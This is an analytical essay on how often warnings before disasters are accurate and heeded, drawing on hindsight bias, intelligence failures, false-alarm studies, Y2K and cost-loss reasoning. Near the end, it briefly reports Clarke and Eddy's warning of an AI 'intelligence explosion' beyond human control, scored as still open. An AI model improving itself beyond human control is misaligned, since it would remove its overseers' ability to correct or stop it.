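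Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) found a clear effect in 890 people, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference in 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when all the comparisons were pooled. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists one success and two failures, but the failures have such similar titles and wording that they may be the same experiment. Fischhoff's own retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that other researchers have found the bias in many kinds of laboratory and real-world settings, and that warning people about it has no discernible effect.

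If the laboratory figures are a guide, hindsight bias is modest. In the first experiment, learning that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it. At that rate, an accident that a fair judge would have given a 10% chance beforehand would seem to have had an 18% chance. Some of that increase may be justified, since the collapse of a dam is evidence that the dam was weak. But Fischhoff's students were not judging a disaster they had followed in the news, and what people read after a real disaster can strengthen the bias. In *Hindsight Bias after Reading Wikipedia Articles across Cultures*, 446 people in six countries read one of two versions of an article about the Fukushima plant, written with or without knowledge of the accident. The version written with that knowledge increased readers' hindsight bias.

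Hindsight bias matters more for judging how good a warning was than for establishing that it existed. The date on Roger Boisjoly's memo shows that he wrote it in July 1985. But a reader who knows how Challenger was lost can easily mistake the memo for a prediction about cold weather.

### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, described the problem more than a decade before Fischhoff measured it. Fischhoff writes in *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his early work, that her 1962 book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced him.

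Wohlstetter concluded that the United States had never before had so complete an intelligence picture of an enemy. *The Intractability of Strategic Surprise* (Institute for National Strategic Studies, 1996) lists the ability to read Japan's most important diplomatic code, the navy's analysis of Japanese radio traffic, and very good political analysis from the embassy in Tokyo. Wohlstetter called clues that pointed to the attack "signals" and clues that pointed elsewhere or meant nothing "noise". Many messages suggested that Japan would move south or into Siberia, commanders in Hawaii were more worried about sabotage than attack, and earlier alerts had been false alarms. She wrote that "after the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear", but an analyst in November 1941 could not tell which messages were the signals.

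The Japanese attack on the Philippines shows how much people's reading of a signal depends on what they already believe. News of Pearl Harbor reached Manila nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck there too, but American commanders still didn't expect an immediate air attack. They wrongly thought Japanese fighters could not fly that far from Formosa (now Taiwan), and they knew Japan's six large carriers were busy at Pearl Harbor.

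Wohlstetter's argument also raises doubts about the "first law of intelligence failure", the idea that signals always turn up in the files after a surprise. If signals are just as common in quiet years, finding them afterwards proves little. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, tested this on about 45,500 declassified US State Department cables about Afghanistan and Iran, dating from 1973 to the Soviet invasion and the Iranian Revolution in 1979. A language model turned each cable into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and an algorithm picked out the cables that differed sharply from others sent within the same 90 days.

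These unusual cables were slightly more common in the first half of the period and did not cluster before the two crises. One from 1978 passed on a report that Ayatollah Khomeini, who would soon lead the revolution, was getting arms from Libya. But others from 1973 and 1976 described student protests and labour unrest in Iran that came to nothing. Shifts in the subject matter of the cables as a whole did become more frequent as the crises approached, though not dramatically.

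The results, however, are better evidence about signs than about explicit warnings. An unusual cable is not necessarily a warning. For example, one of the strongest outliers was about dried apricots. An explicit warning would also count as only one cable, no matter how important it was. The American ambassador in Tehran sent such a warning in November 1978, in a telegram called "Thinking the Unthinkable" that discussed the possible fall of the Shah.

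Wohlstetter's argument is weaker where warnings were explicit and few. Engineers told TEPCO's executive about the 15.7-metre tsunami in person, so he did not have to find the warning among thousands of messages. In 1990 Kuwait's rulers received secret American photographs of Iraqi troops massing on their border, but the day before the invasion they still believed Saddam Hussein was bluffing, partly because they had been able to buy Iraq off in earlier crises. Even in intelligence work, what Erik Dahl calls the contrarian school blames a lack of actionable information more than noise, according to E-International Relations.

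Pilots explicitly warned of the danger from helicopters at Reagan National Airport in Washington years before an army helicopter and an airliner collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people. The New Atlantis' *If the Reagan Airport crash was “waiting to happen,” why didn’t anyone stop it?* quotes reports that pilots had sent to a federal safety system after similar encounters with helicopters. Reports from 1991 and 1993 called the situation "an accident waiting to happen", and pilots complained again in 2006 and 2013. But the system collects reports about airports all over the country, and pilots may have used the same phrase about many where no collision followed.

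### Studying only disasters

In *Why Postmortems Fail* (2022), the political scientist Robert Jervis criticised official inquiries for studying failures without comparing them with successes. An inquiry may find that officials clung to old assumptions before a surprise attack, but that helps to explain the surprise only if officials who were not surprised clung to theirs less. In a passage quoted in *Barry Turner*, Charles Perrow similarly called accident investigators' work "left censored", meaning that it leaves out the systems that survived.

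Choosing disasters because they had a warning inflates the warning rate, though studying only disasters doesn't by itself distort it. Suppose that 40 out of 100 disasters had a mechanism warning, and that journalists write about three-quarters of those 40, because a neglected memo makes a good story, but only a quarter of the other 60. The well-known disasters would then include 30 with a warning and 15 without, so the warning rate would appear to be 67% instead of 40%.

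It isn't hard to find cases where the same warnings or precursors led to no disaster:

- Seven of the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger had damage in the field joints, and all seven landed safely. Five more shuttles flew safely between Boisjoly's memo and the accident.
- Burst tyres had punctured Concorde's fuel tanks on five flights before the crash of 2000, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Flirting with Disaster*.
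- Bert Dunn's memo about cooling water applied to other reactors that his company had built, but only Three Mile Island had a meltdown.
- Australia had a housing bubble and an economist who predicted a recession because of debt, but it avoided the recession.

The warnings in these cases may still have been right. The pilot who complained about Reagan Airport in 1991 was right about the danger, but anyone who checked the prediction ten or even thirty years later would have called it a false alarm. Finding out how much more often disaster follows when someone has given a warning requires comparing cases with and without warnings.

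Wohlstetter's later *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* (1965) compares the weeks before the Japanese attack with those before the Cuban missile crisis, when the Americans discovered the missiles early enough to respond. This was an improvement on studying Pearl Harbor alone, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

### Two hundred forecasters

If enough people make predictions, some will be right by luck. Suppose 200 people each make one prediction that has a 1% chance of matching a later event by accident. If the predictions are independent, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. On average two will be right, and reporters who interview those two afterwards will have no reason to look for the other 198.

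Luck is a much weaker explanation if we count only specific predictions, because a guesser then has to get the weak point right as well as the kind of disaster. Counting only predictions backed by evidence weakens it further, because that excludes most of the people who were only guessing. The table uses invented figures to show the effect of each requirement.

| Predictions considered | Chance that each is right by luck | Chance that at least one is right |
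|---|---|---|
| 200 vague ones | 1% | 87% |
| 200 specific ones | 0.01% | 2% |
| 10 vague ones from people with evidence | 1% | 10% |
| 10 specific ones from people with evidence | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Luck is a good explanation when a newsletter writer who predicted a crash at some point turns out to be right, but a poor one for Boisjoly's warning, because he had seen the damaged seals. Insiders can also make many predictions, however. If Thiokol's engineers had written equally alarmed memos about a hundred other parts of the booster, the memo about the seals would be much less impressive, so ruling out luck requires counting the other memos.

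Forecasters also copy one another. If all 200 made the same prediction, it would have only a 1% chance of matching a disaster, but a match would make all 200 look prescient. A long list of people who predicted a disaster is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless they reached their conclusions independently.

### Missing warnings

Some real warnings never enter the count, many of them because governments keep them secret. Secrecy can also stop a warning from working. According to the publisher's summary of Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor*, security requirements silenced some of the signals in 1941. Official inquiries may not reveal the secret warnings. Jervis (2017), reviewing the British inquiry into the Iraq war, could not tell from its report whether security considerations had kept the inquiry's members from seeing or publishing any documents.

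Secrecy may also distort alarm accuracy, though the direction is hard to predict. Kern and colleagues note that intelligence successes are more likely to stay classified than failures, which would hide warnings that people heeded. But a secret warning of an attack that nobody was planning may also stay classified, because investigators have no reason to ask for it.

Other warnings were never written down. If Robert Ebeling had told Thiokol's managers in a corridor to stop shipping booster motors, they might have remembered the conversation differently after the accident, and nobody could have checked. Written warnings can also be lost, since a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to destroy an embarrassing memo, and a flood or fire can destroy the office that held it.

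Warnings are probably missing from the record most often because nobody looked for them. Abdelwanees Ashoor's paper about the valley above Derna appeared in a Libyan journal, and foreign reporters might never have found it if the flood had been smaller. After Challenger, a presidential commission could question the engineers and go through the company's files. The problem is therefore likely to be worst for obscure disasters. A list of famous cases will tend to overstate the warning rate, while a quick search of a random sample would tend to understate it.

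### A fair test

A study that avoided most of these errors would have five steps:

1. Define the disasters by harm. Researchers could list every event in a thirty-year period that killed at least 1,000 people or cost at least $10 billion, and draw a random sample from the list.
2. Match each disaster with several similar cases that ended well, such as a comparable dam in equally heavy rain or a bank with similar loans in the same boom. Include near misses too.
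3. Search equally hard for warnings in every case, and record the searches that find nothing.
4. Have people grade the warnings without knowing which cases ended in disaster.
5. Check whether anyone acted on the warnings in the cases that ended well, to separate heeded warnings from false alarms.

It is important that graders not know the outcome, because telling them to ignore it doesn't work. Medicine has the same problem. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains that reviewers who know a patient's final diagnosis overestimate how likely it was at the time.

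Keeping graders unaware of the outcome is also difficult. They would recognise a memo about shuttle seals even with the names removed, and they can't tell whether a warning identified the true mechanism without knowing how the disaster happened. One solution is to have some graders record what each document predicted, including the weak point and the proposed remedy, without knowing the outcome. A separate team would describe how each disaster happened without seeing the warnings. Someone would compare the predictions with the descriptions only after both teams had finished.

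Suppose such a study found mechanism warnings before 20 of 50 disasters and in 45 of 450 matched cases that ended well. The warning rate would be 40%, compared with 10% where nothing happened, so a warning would be a useful sign of danger. But it would be wrong to conclude that 20 of 65 warnings, or 31%, come true, because the researchers decided how many cases without a disaster to include. If only one plant in 1,000 has a disaster in a given year, alarm accuracy is

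(0.001 × 0.4) / (0.001 × 0.4 + 0.999 × 0.1),

or about 0.4%.

Researchers have struggled with less ambitious comparisons. *Forensic investigations of disasters* describes an international effort to study the root causes of disasters and combine the results in a meta-analysis. The meta-analysis never happened because the studies used such different methods. The project had no adequate arrangement for selecting or overseeing the studies, and no money for in-depth comparisons.

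Kern and colleagues suggest a prospective experiment to avoid hindsight altogether. One group of analysts would secretly label the signals in a stream of reports before anyone knew the outcome, and a control group would judge the same reports without looking for signals. For rare catastrophes this could take decades, but aviation offers a quicker start. Anyone can search the database of pilots' safety reports for the phrase "accident waiting to happen". Researchers could remove the airports' names, have graders assess how specific each report was, and count how many of those airports later had the accident the pilots had warned about.

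## How often are warnings false, and how often are they heeded?

Many warnings are false, and others only look false because people heeded them and prevented the harm. Researchers have counted each kind in a few fields, but nobody has measured how accurate warnings are for catastrophes in general.

Most warnings can be false even if nearly every catastrophe was preceded by one. Suppose there are 1,000 hazards, such as dams, chemical works and banks. Ten end in catastrophe, and somebody had warned of nine of those. The other 990 do no great harm, but somebody had warned of 300 of them too.

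| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 | 300 | 309 |
| No warning | 1 | 690 | 691 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The warning rate is 9 in 10, or 90%. Alarm accuracy is 9 in 309, or about 3%.

A warning is still useful evidence here. Before a warning, the odds that a given hazard ends in catastrophe are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. After one, they are 9 to 300, or about 1 to 33. The odds roughly triple because people warned of 90% of the hazards that ended in catastrophe and only about 30% of the rest. The absence of a warning is also evidence, since only 1 in 691 of the hazards without one ended in catastrophe.

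### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The largest study of false alarms, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, covers health and the environment. Hansen and Tickner wrote it for the second volume of the European Environment Agency's "Late lessons" histories. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, and checked each one against current science.

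They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and scientists later had at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk didn't exist. They put four cases in this category and sorted the other 84 into five others. The numbers below are tallied from their list.

| Category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | There was a hazard, and people or nature were exposed to it | Acid rain |
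| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Somebody raised the alarm, but regulators did nothing | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics dismissed one harm and overlooked others | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
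| False positive | 4 | Regulators acted, and the risk proved not to exist | Saccharin |

The most damaging of the four confirmed cases began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a new strain of swine flu and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918–19, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million Americans had received the vaccine by December, when the government suspended the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but others thought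 it would then take too long to reach people.

In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats, apparently through a mechanism that doesn't operate in people. American regulators stopped approving new uses of food irradiation in the late 1960s, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. Later reviews found such food safe to eat. The fourth case was Southern corn leaf blight. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in case the blight returned. It returned but did much less damage than in 1970, probably because of the weather. That warning was wrong only about the size of the harm, so calling it false is rather harsh.

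The figure of four is low mainly because the definition leaves out false alarms that regulators dismissed. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was one of the best-known false alarms of recent decades and led many British parents to refuse the vaccine, but it doesn't count because health agencies kept recommending vaccination. The count therefore falls as regulators get better at dismissing unfounded alarms.

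A looser definition would also count the eleven alarms that nobody acted on, which gives 15 false alarms out of 88, or 17%. The count of 15 is slightly too high, because one of the eleven concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure women. If every undecided case also turned out to be harmless, the total would be 47, or 53%.

Critics also dispute the 28 "real" risks. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, first published the result and concluded that fear of false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that they had labelled highly uncertain risks as real. For example, regulators often assume the worst about a chemical as a precaution, and Cox objected that the study treated such assumptions as facts.

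The 88 cases are all warnings that critics had already called false, so the list leaves out true warnings that everyone accepted. These percentages therefore don't measure how often warnings in general are accurate. They are better evidence of how often the critics were right. If the classification is roughly correct, about a third of the warnings they dismissed were sound.

### A list made before the answers were known

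Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a better sample. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how he took 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971 from Edward Lawless's 1977 book. Mazur then used a further generation of research to judge who had been right. He found that 18 of the warnings (58%) were valid and 13 were not.

This is far above the 3% in the invented example, partly because Mazur counted a warning as valid if the threat to health was real, even if it never became a catastrophe. The 31 warnings had also all attracted enough attention to become public controversies. Many others must have been dropped after a few telephone calls, and those were probably weaker on average.

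### Plots that failed

Heeded warnings are hard to count because few people write about disasters that didn't happen. Terrorism is a partial exception, since foiled plots often end in arrests and trials. In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) collected 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and October 2010, excluding those in Iraq and Afghanistan. He counted an attack as unsuccessful if it never took place, or if it killed none of its intended victims and caused no significant destruction.

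| How the plot failed | Plots |
|---|---|
| Police, intelligence or security services stopped it | 128 |
| The attackers tried and failed | 15 |
| The plotters called it off | 9 |
| Unknown or disputed | 24 |

The authorities stopped 89 of the 128 plots inside the United States. In 66 of those 89, they had help from informants, undercover agents or tips from the public. Intercepted calls, emails or online messages played a part in only 11.

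In January 2006, a group of men took a video to a shop in New Jersey to have it copied onto a DVD. A shop employee saw that it showed men firing what looked like automatic rifles, and he called the police the next day. The FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months. The men had been planning to attack soldiers at Fort Dix, and a jury later convicted five of them of conspiring to kill military personnel. The employee knew neither the target nor the date. His warning worked because the police passed it on and the FBI found out the rest.

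Not all of the 128 plots are heeded warnings. Luck played a part in nine, as when a customs officer became suspicious of a man driving into Washington state in December 1999 with plans to set off a bomb. Some of the others might never have led to an attack. Six men from Lackawanna, near Buffalo, had trained at an al-Qaeda camp in 2001, and an anonymous letter alerted the FBI to them. But investigators found no firm evidence that they intended any attack, and many observers have called the case an overreaction. People can therefore disagree about whether an arrest was a heeded warning or a false alarm.

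Dahl admits that he studied only failed plots, so he can't say whether informants and tips were just as common before attacks that succeeded. His figures show that the authorities have heeded many warnings, but calculating the share they heeded would require a count of every tip, including the ones the police threw away. The number of foiled plots is also uncertain, because governments keep some secret and have an interest in exaggerating others.

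### The millennium bug

The best-known dispute over whether a warning was heeded or false concerns the "millennium bug". For decades, programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read "00" as 1900 instead of 2000. The flaw was real. Martyn Thomas, who later led the accounting firm Deloitte's international work on the bug, told Columbia Engineering that in the late 1980s a British shop's computer rejected a delivery of tinned meat because the use-by date was 01/00 and the computer treated the meat as more than 80 years old.

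By the 1990s people feared much worse. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls newspaper stories about power cuts, failing water supplies and vanishing bank records. Governments and companies spent between $300 billion and $500 billion on checks and repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

Quiggin (2004) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money spent on fixing the Y2K bug was wasted. Italy's official body for dealing with the bug didn't meet until February 1999, Eastern European countries did almost nothing, and many small American businesses weren't ready, but none of them suffered serious trouble. The consultancy Gartner had expected about 35% of the failures to occur already in 1999, partly because many organisations' 2000 financial year began then. No critical system failed that year, and Quiggin thinks people should have concluded that few would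 fail in 2000. For most systems, he would have waited for a fault to appear and then fixed it.

Defenders of the Y2K repairs reply that other people's work protected those who hadn't prepared. According to The Conversation, software companies distributed corrections worldwide, so Italian computers benefited from American repairs. Quiggin answers that Australia could then have saved its money by copying Italy. That is a fair point about Australia but not about the whole world, because somebody had to write the corrections.

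The strongest evidence against waiting for faults to appear before fixing them comes from British hospitals. According to Gulf Times, a computer system used by nine of them miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong Down's syndrome test results. Nobody realised until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. A company can quickly repair a payroll program that crashes, but it can't repair an error until someone notices it.

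Quiggin and Thomas both had a stake in the question, since Quiggin had published sceptical newspaper articles in 1998 and 1999 and Thomas had worked on the repairs. It seems likely that the warning about the mechanism was true and that some repairs prevented real harm, but that the predictions of general collapse were false, since even badly prepared countries avoided collapse. It is still unclear how much of the spending was necessary. Australia's programme cost about 12 billion Australian dollars, but the 17-page official report on it did not compare costs with benefits.

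### The prevention paradox

A true warning that people heed looks just like a false one afterwards. Many people call this the prevention paradox, although epidemiologists also use that name for something else. In the example of 1,000 hazards, suppose that 60 of the 300 apparent false alarms came to nothing only because somebody strengthened the dam or closed the plant. Then 69 of the 309 warnings were right, or 22%, but anyone who counted only the warnings followed by a catastrophe would still get 3%.

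The prevention paradox makes useful spending look wasteful in hindsight, but the absence of a disaster doesn't prove that the spending was needed. Quiggin noticed that the people responsible for fixing the millennium bug could attribute the lack of trouble to their own work. Anyone who advised against the repairs would have gained little by being right and risked blame, and perhaps a lawsuit, for any failure. These incentives encourage people to spend too much on prevention.

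Investigators can sometimes distinguish a false warning from one that was heeded and prevented a disaster. They can look at places that took no precautions, as Quiggin did with Italy, provided that precautions taken elsewhere didn't protect those places. They can look for smaller failures that precautions didn't prevent, such as the hospital tests. Or they can test the mechanism directly, as researchers did before they came to doubt that saccharin causes cancer in people. None of these methods works well for a danger that threatens the whole world at once and that nobody can safely test.

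### The Cassandra coefficient

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy believe that people can often recognise a true warning in advance. In *Warnings* (2017) they studied seven experts who had predicted a disaster and been ignored. From these cases they developed the "Cassandra coefficient", a set of 24 factors under four headings:

- **The warning.** For instance, has such a thing never happened before? Clarke and Eddy think people wrongly dismiss unprecedented events.
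- **The decision-makers.** Is responsibility spread over several people, or is the problem too technical for them?
- **The person giving the warning.** Is this a proven expert with data, and perhaps an off-putting personality?
- **The critics.** Do they have a personal or professional stake in the matter, or reject the warning without being experts themselves?

The method has no formula for adding up the answers. Garber (2017) notes in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* that it relies on an analyst's subjective judgement.

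The main objection is that Clarke and Eddy fitted the coefficient to warnings that proved correct, without counting, for instance, the off-putting people who were wrong. Many of the factors also seem to measure why people ignore a warning rather than whether it is correct, and people ignore false warnings for the same reasons. A false warning would score quite high if it concerned something unprecedented and complicated, and a difficult expert gave it to a committee with nobody in charge.

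Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, by a professional investor, applied the coefficient to the warnings about Bernard Madoff's fraudulent investment fund. The scores were low for the warning, moderate for the decision-makers, high for the person giving the warning and low for the critics, so the reviewer would have given the warnings fairly low priority. This is awkward for the method, because Madoff is one of the book's own examples. The reviewer concedes that Clarke and Eddy might score the case differently, but if two careful readers can get opposite answers about a known fraud, the coefficient won't be much help in detecting new ones. The book also describes an analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008. The reviewer says that thousands of people make similar claims about companies, and that the right claims differ too little from the wrong ones.

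Clarke suggested a simpler test at the event MIT News covered. He said that true Cassandras ask other experts to prove their data wrong, and nobody can. The test is sensible and would expose some cranks, but it is less useful for predictions about the distant future, which are hard to refute whether or not they are true.

Mazur's clues have a better basis because he compared true warnings with false ones. A warning was more likely to be valid if it came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than if it came from a government official or a campaign group. It was also more likely to be valid if it did not coincide with other health scares. The amount of news coverage made no difference. With only 31 cases, these clues are rough guides, and Resources points to a famous exception, Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT, which Hansen and Tickner count among the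 real risks. Carson was a writer with some scientific training, and her book appeared soon after two other scares.

### Seven predictions from 2017

The second half of Clarke and Eddy's book covers seven dangers that were still in the future when it was written. Those warnings can now be given a first score, based on events up to early December 2026.

| Danger | What has happened since | Score |
|---|---|---|
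| Pandemics | COVID-19 spread around the world in 2020 and killed millions | Came true in general terms |
| Rapid sea-level rise | The sea is rising by a few millimetres a year | Too early, but well behind the fastest forecast |
| Nuclear winter | No nuclear war | Untested |
| Asteroid impact | No catastrophic impact | Too early |
| Artificial intelligence | Much more capable systems, but no catastrophe | Open |
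| The Internet of Things (household and industrial devices connected to the internet) | Attacks on devices, but no catastrophe | Open |
| Gene editing | A Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018; no catastrophe | Open |

One of the seven dangers, a pandemic, has clearly happened, but this is weak evidence for the coefficient. Many governments and health bodies also expected a pandemic, so nobody needed a special method to find that warning. When Clarke listed the dangers in The Pennsylvania Gazette, he mentioned "antibiotic-resistant disease" and not pandemics, and COVID-19 is caused by a virus, which antibiotics don't treat.

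The sea-level warning is the easiest to check because it included numbers. Clarke said at MIT that the sea could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. To reach even 6 metres by 2050, it would now have to rise by about 25 centimetres a year, roughly fifty times the recent rate. Reaching 6 metres by 2075 would still require about 12 centimetres a year.

The book's AI warning comes from the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and is about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves beyond human control. Clarke and Eddy wrote that most experts expected one by 2040, though Bayesian Investor thinks they overstated how many experts agreed. That date is still 14 years away, and most of the other warnings have no date.

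## When is it reasonable not to act on a warning?

It is reasonable not to act on a warning if protection would cost more than the expected loss it would prevent. Uncertainty alone is seldom a good enough reason not to act on a warning of catastrophe, because even a small chance of a very large loss justifies some spending. A shortage of money or staff is often a better reason.

### Three meanings of "ignored"

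Saying that people ignored a warning implies that they were at fault, but they may never have received it. As Hurricane Dorian approached Florida in 2019, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues surveyed 871 residents of flood-prone areas that forecasters expected it to hit (*Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, 2024). One in four did not know that the hurricane could affect their area, although hurricane and flood warnings were in force along the coast.

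Some people receive a warning and disbelieve it, as Kuwait's rulers did before Iraq invaded in 1990. Whether they are at fault depends on the evidence they had.

People may also believe a warning but decide that protection isn't worth the burden. Responsible Statecraft's *How crisis warning works* gives the example of al-Qaeda before September 2001. American intelligence agencies had accurately described the group's aims and its leader's whereabouts, but no president could have won support for invading Afghanistan on the strength of a warning. That is a good reason for not invading, but a poor one for not checking air passengers more carefully, which would have been a much smaller burden. Officials who say that protection was too burdensome need to have considered the easier measures too.

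### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters use a simple rule to decide when a warning justifies action. Suppose that protection costs C, that the harm has probability p, and that protection would avert a loss of L. Someone who protects pays C for certain, while someone who doesn't loses pL on average. Protection is therefore worthwhile when

p > C/L.

If C = 1 and L = 100, the threshold is 1%. For 100 warnings that each have a 1% chance of being right, protecting every time costs 100, the same as the average loss from never protecting. A rational person would therefore accept up to 99 false alarms for each real one. If each warning had a 5% chance of being right, there would be 19 false alarms for each real one, and spending 100 on protection would avert losses of 500 on average.

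Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied the rule to Aesop's fable. They supposed that six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help the shepherd boy, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. C/L is then $60/$600, or 0.1. The boy should shout whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf, even if up to nine in ten of his shouts are false. The villagers stopped coming too soon, when about two-thirds of his shouts had been false.

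Frequent false alarms don't prove that people were right to stop heeding warnings. Even if only 3% of warnings come true, acting on all of them is worthwhile as long as protection costs less than 3% of the loss it would prevent.

### Partial protection, permanent losses and other people's money

Protection often prevents only part of the harm. If a floodwall that costs 1 would prevent only 20 of the 100 in damage, L is 20 and the threshold rises to 5%.

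A permanent loss is usually larger than it first appears. Suppose a firm has a 0.5% chance each year of a loss of 100, which would bankrupt it, and protection costs 1 a year. The average loss is only 0.5 a year, but bankruptcy would also end the firm's future profits. If those are worth another 200, L is 300, the threshold is 1/300, or about 0.33%, and the firm should pay. Waiting for a first failure before acting is also more dangerous when the damage can't be repaired. Some protective measures, such as demolishing a plant, are permanent too, which is a reason to find out more first if the danger isn't immediate.

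The simple rule also assumes that whoever pays for protection would suffer the loss. Suppose protection would cost a chemical company 1 and prevent 100 in damage, 90 of which would fall on its neighbours. The company's own threshold for acting is 1/10, or 10%, while the threshold for everyone together is 1%. If a warning has a 5% chance of being right, the company has a selfish reason to ignore it, and its neighbours could reasonably object. Making the company liable for all the damage would lower its threshold, but any damages beyond what it could pay before going bankrupt would have no further effect. People can also have a reason to spend too much on protection if somebody else is paying.

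### "The warning was too uncertain"

On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers could not prove that the booster joint would fail. Requiring such proof means acting on a warning only when disaster is nearly certain. Statisticians later estimated that waiting for the joints to warm to 60°F would have reduced the chance of a catastrophic failure from about 13% to about 2%. A delay would therefore have been worthwhile if it cost less than about 11% of the value of the shuttle and its crew. Boisjoly couldn't give the managers a probability, but they didn't need a precise one to judge whether the added risk from the cold outweighed the cost of a delay.

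Expert disagreement about a risk can change how much is worth spending on protection without reducing that amount to zero. In one estimate, a TEPCO subsidiary put the chance of a 10-metre tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi at slightly under 1 in 100,000 a year. Judging from sediments, huge tsunamis struck the wider region about once in 1,000 years. Suppose the loss was the 13.3 trillion yen in damages that the Tokyo District Court calculated, and the plant was to run for ten more years. Full protection was then worth about 1.3 billion yen by the subsidiary's estimate, or about 133 billion if the regional rate applied to the plant. An executive who saw only a 10% chance that the regional rate applied should still have been willing to spend about 14 billion while the company studied the question further. Whether that would have covered watertight doors depends on their cost.

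Under this rule, a larger predicted loss lowers the probability needed to justify acting, so anyone could seem to justify a precaution by describing a big enough catastrophe. But the probability has to depend on evidence. An unsupported prediction that the world will end on a given day may have a probability far below even a tiny threshold. "Too uncertain" is therefore a reasonable defence if it means that nobody had evidence for the danger, but a weak one if it means only that the harm might not have happened. The rule is still difficult to apply, because hardly anyone can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 10 million, especially for a danger with no precedent.

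### Too many warnings to fund

A better reply from institutions is that they receive too many warnings to act on all of them. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 warnings, each with a 1.5% chance of being right. Protection costs 1 in each case and would avert a loss of 100. Every warning passes the test, but the agency's budget of 100 covers only 100 of them. On average, 13 or 14 of the other 900 will end in disaster. After each disaster, investigators will find a warning that officials received, believed and did not act on, even though the agency may have spent its money as well as it could.

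An agency with a limited budget should rank measures by pL/C, the average loss averted per unit spent, and fund the highest-ranked first. If its money would otherwise avert 3 units of loss per unit spent, its threshold for acting rises from C/L to 3C/L, which is 3% in this example. It can reasonably decline to act on a warning that has a 1.5% chance of being right.

Only officials who compared the warnings can use this defence. It also moves some of the blame to whoever set the budget. Protecting against all 1,000 dangers would cost 1,000 and avert losses of 1,500 on average, so the legislature should have provided more money unless it had better uses for it.

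### Near misses

People don't always weigh risks as the rule requires, partly because they mistake a lucky escape for evidence of safety. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which only luck prevented a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. In further experiments, people who learned of earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They seemed to feel safer, though they didn't necessarily think failure had become less likely. Vaughan describes something similar across a whole organisation in her account of how NASA came to accept damaged O-rings.

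*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people with information about a near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. This was true of both the general public and people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters. Near misses also strongly affected decisions about whether to evacuate.

However, the effect of a near miss depends on how people describe it. In a later experiment, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found that people protected themselves less after a near miss with no bad consequences than after one with obvious harm or when they had no information. *Close encounters* (Dillon) explains that people can see the same event as a disaster they avoided or as one that almost happened, so a hurricane that turns away at the last moment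 may reassure one family and frighten another.

More recent studies have found smaller effects. *The near-miss effect in flood risk estimation* (Bogani, Faccenda and colleagues, 2023) tested 241 people in and around Milan, where the Seveso River often floods. All of them read about the river's history of flooding, and half also read that it had stayed within its banks during a severe storm in 2018 that caused disasters nearby. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read about the near miss rated the risk of future floods at 3.92 on average, compared with 4.47 for the others (p = 0.008). The effect was about the same whether or not people lived in the flood zone. But reading about the near miss did not significantly change how willing people were to protect their homes or buy insurance. There was only an indirect effect, in which people who saw less risk expected less damage and therefore planned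 less protection.

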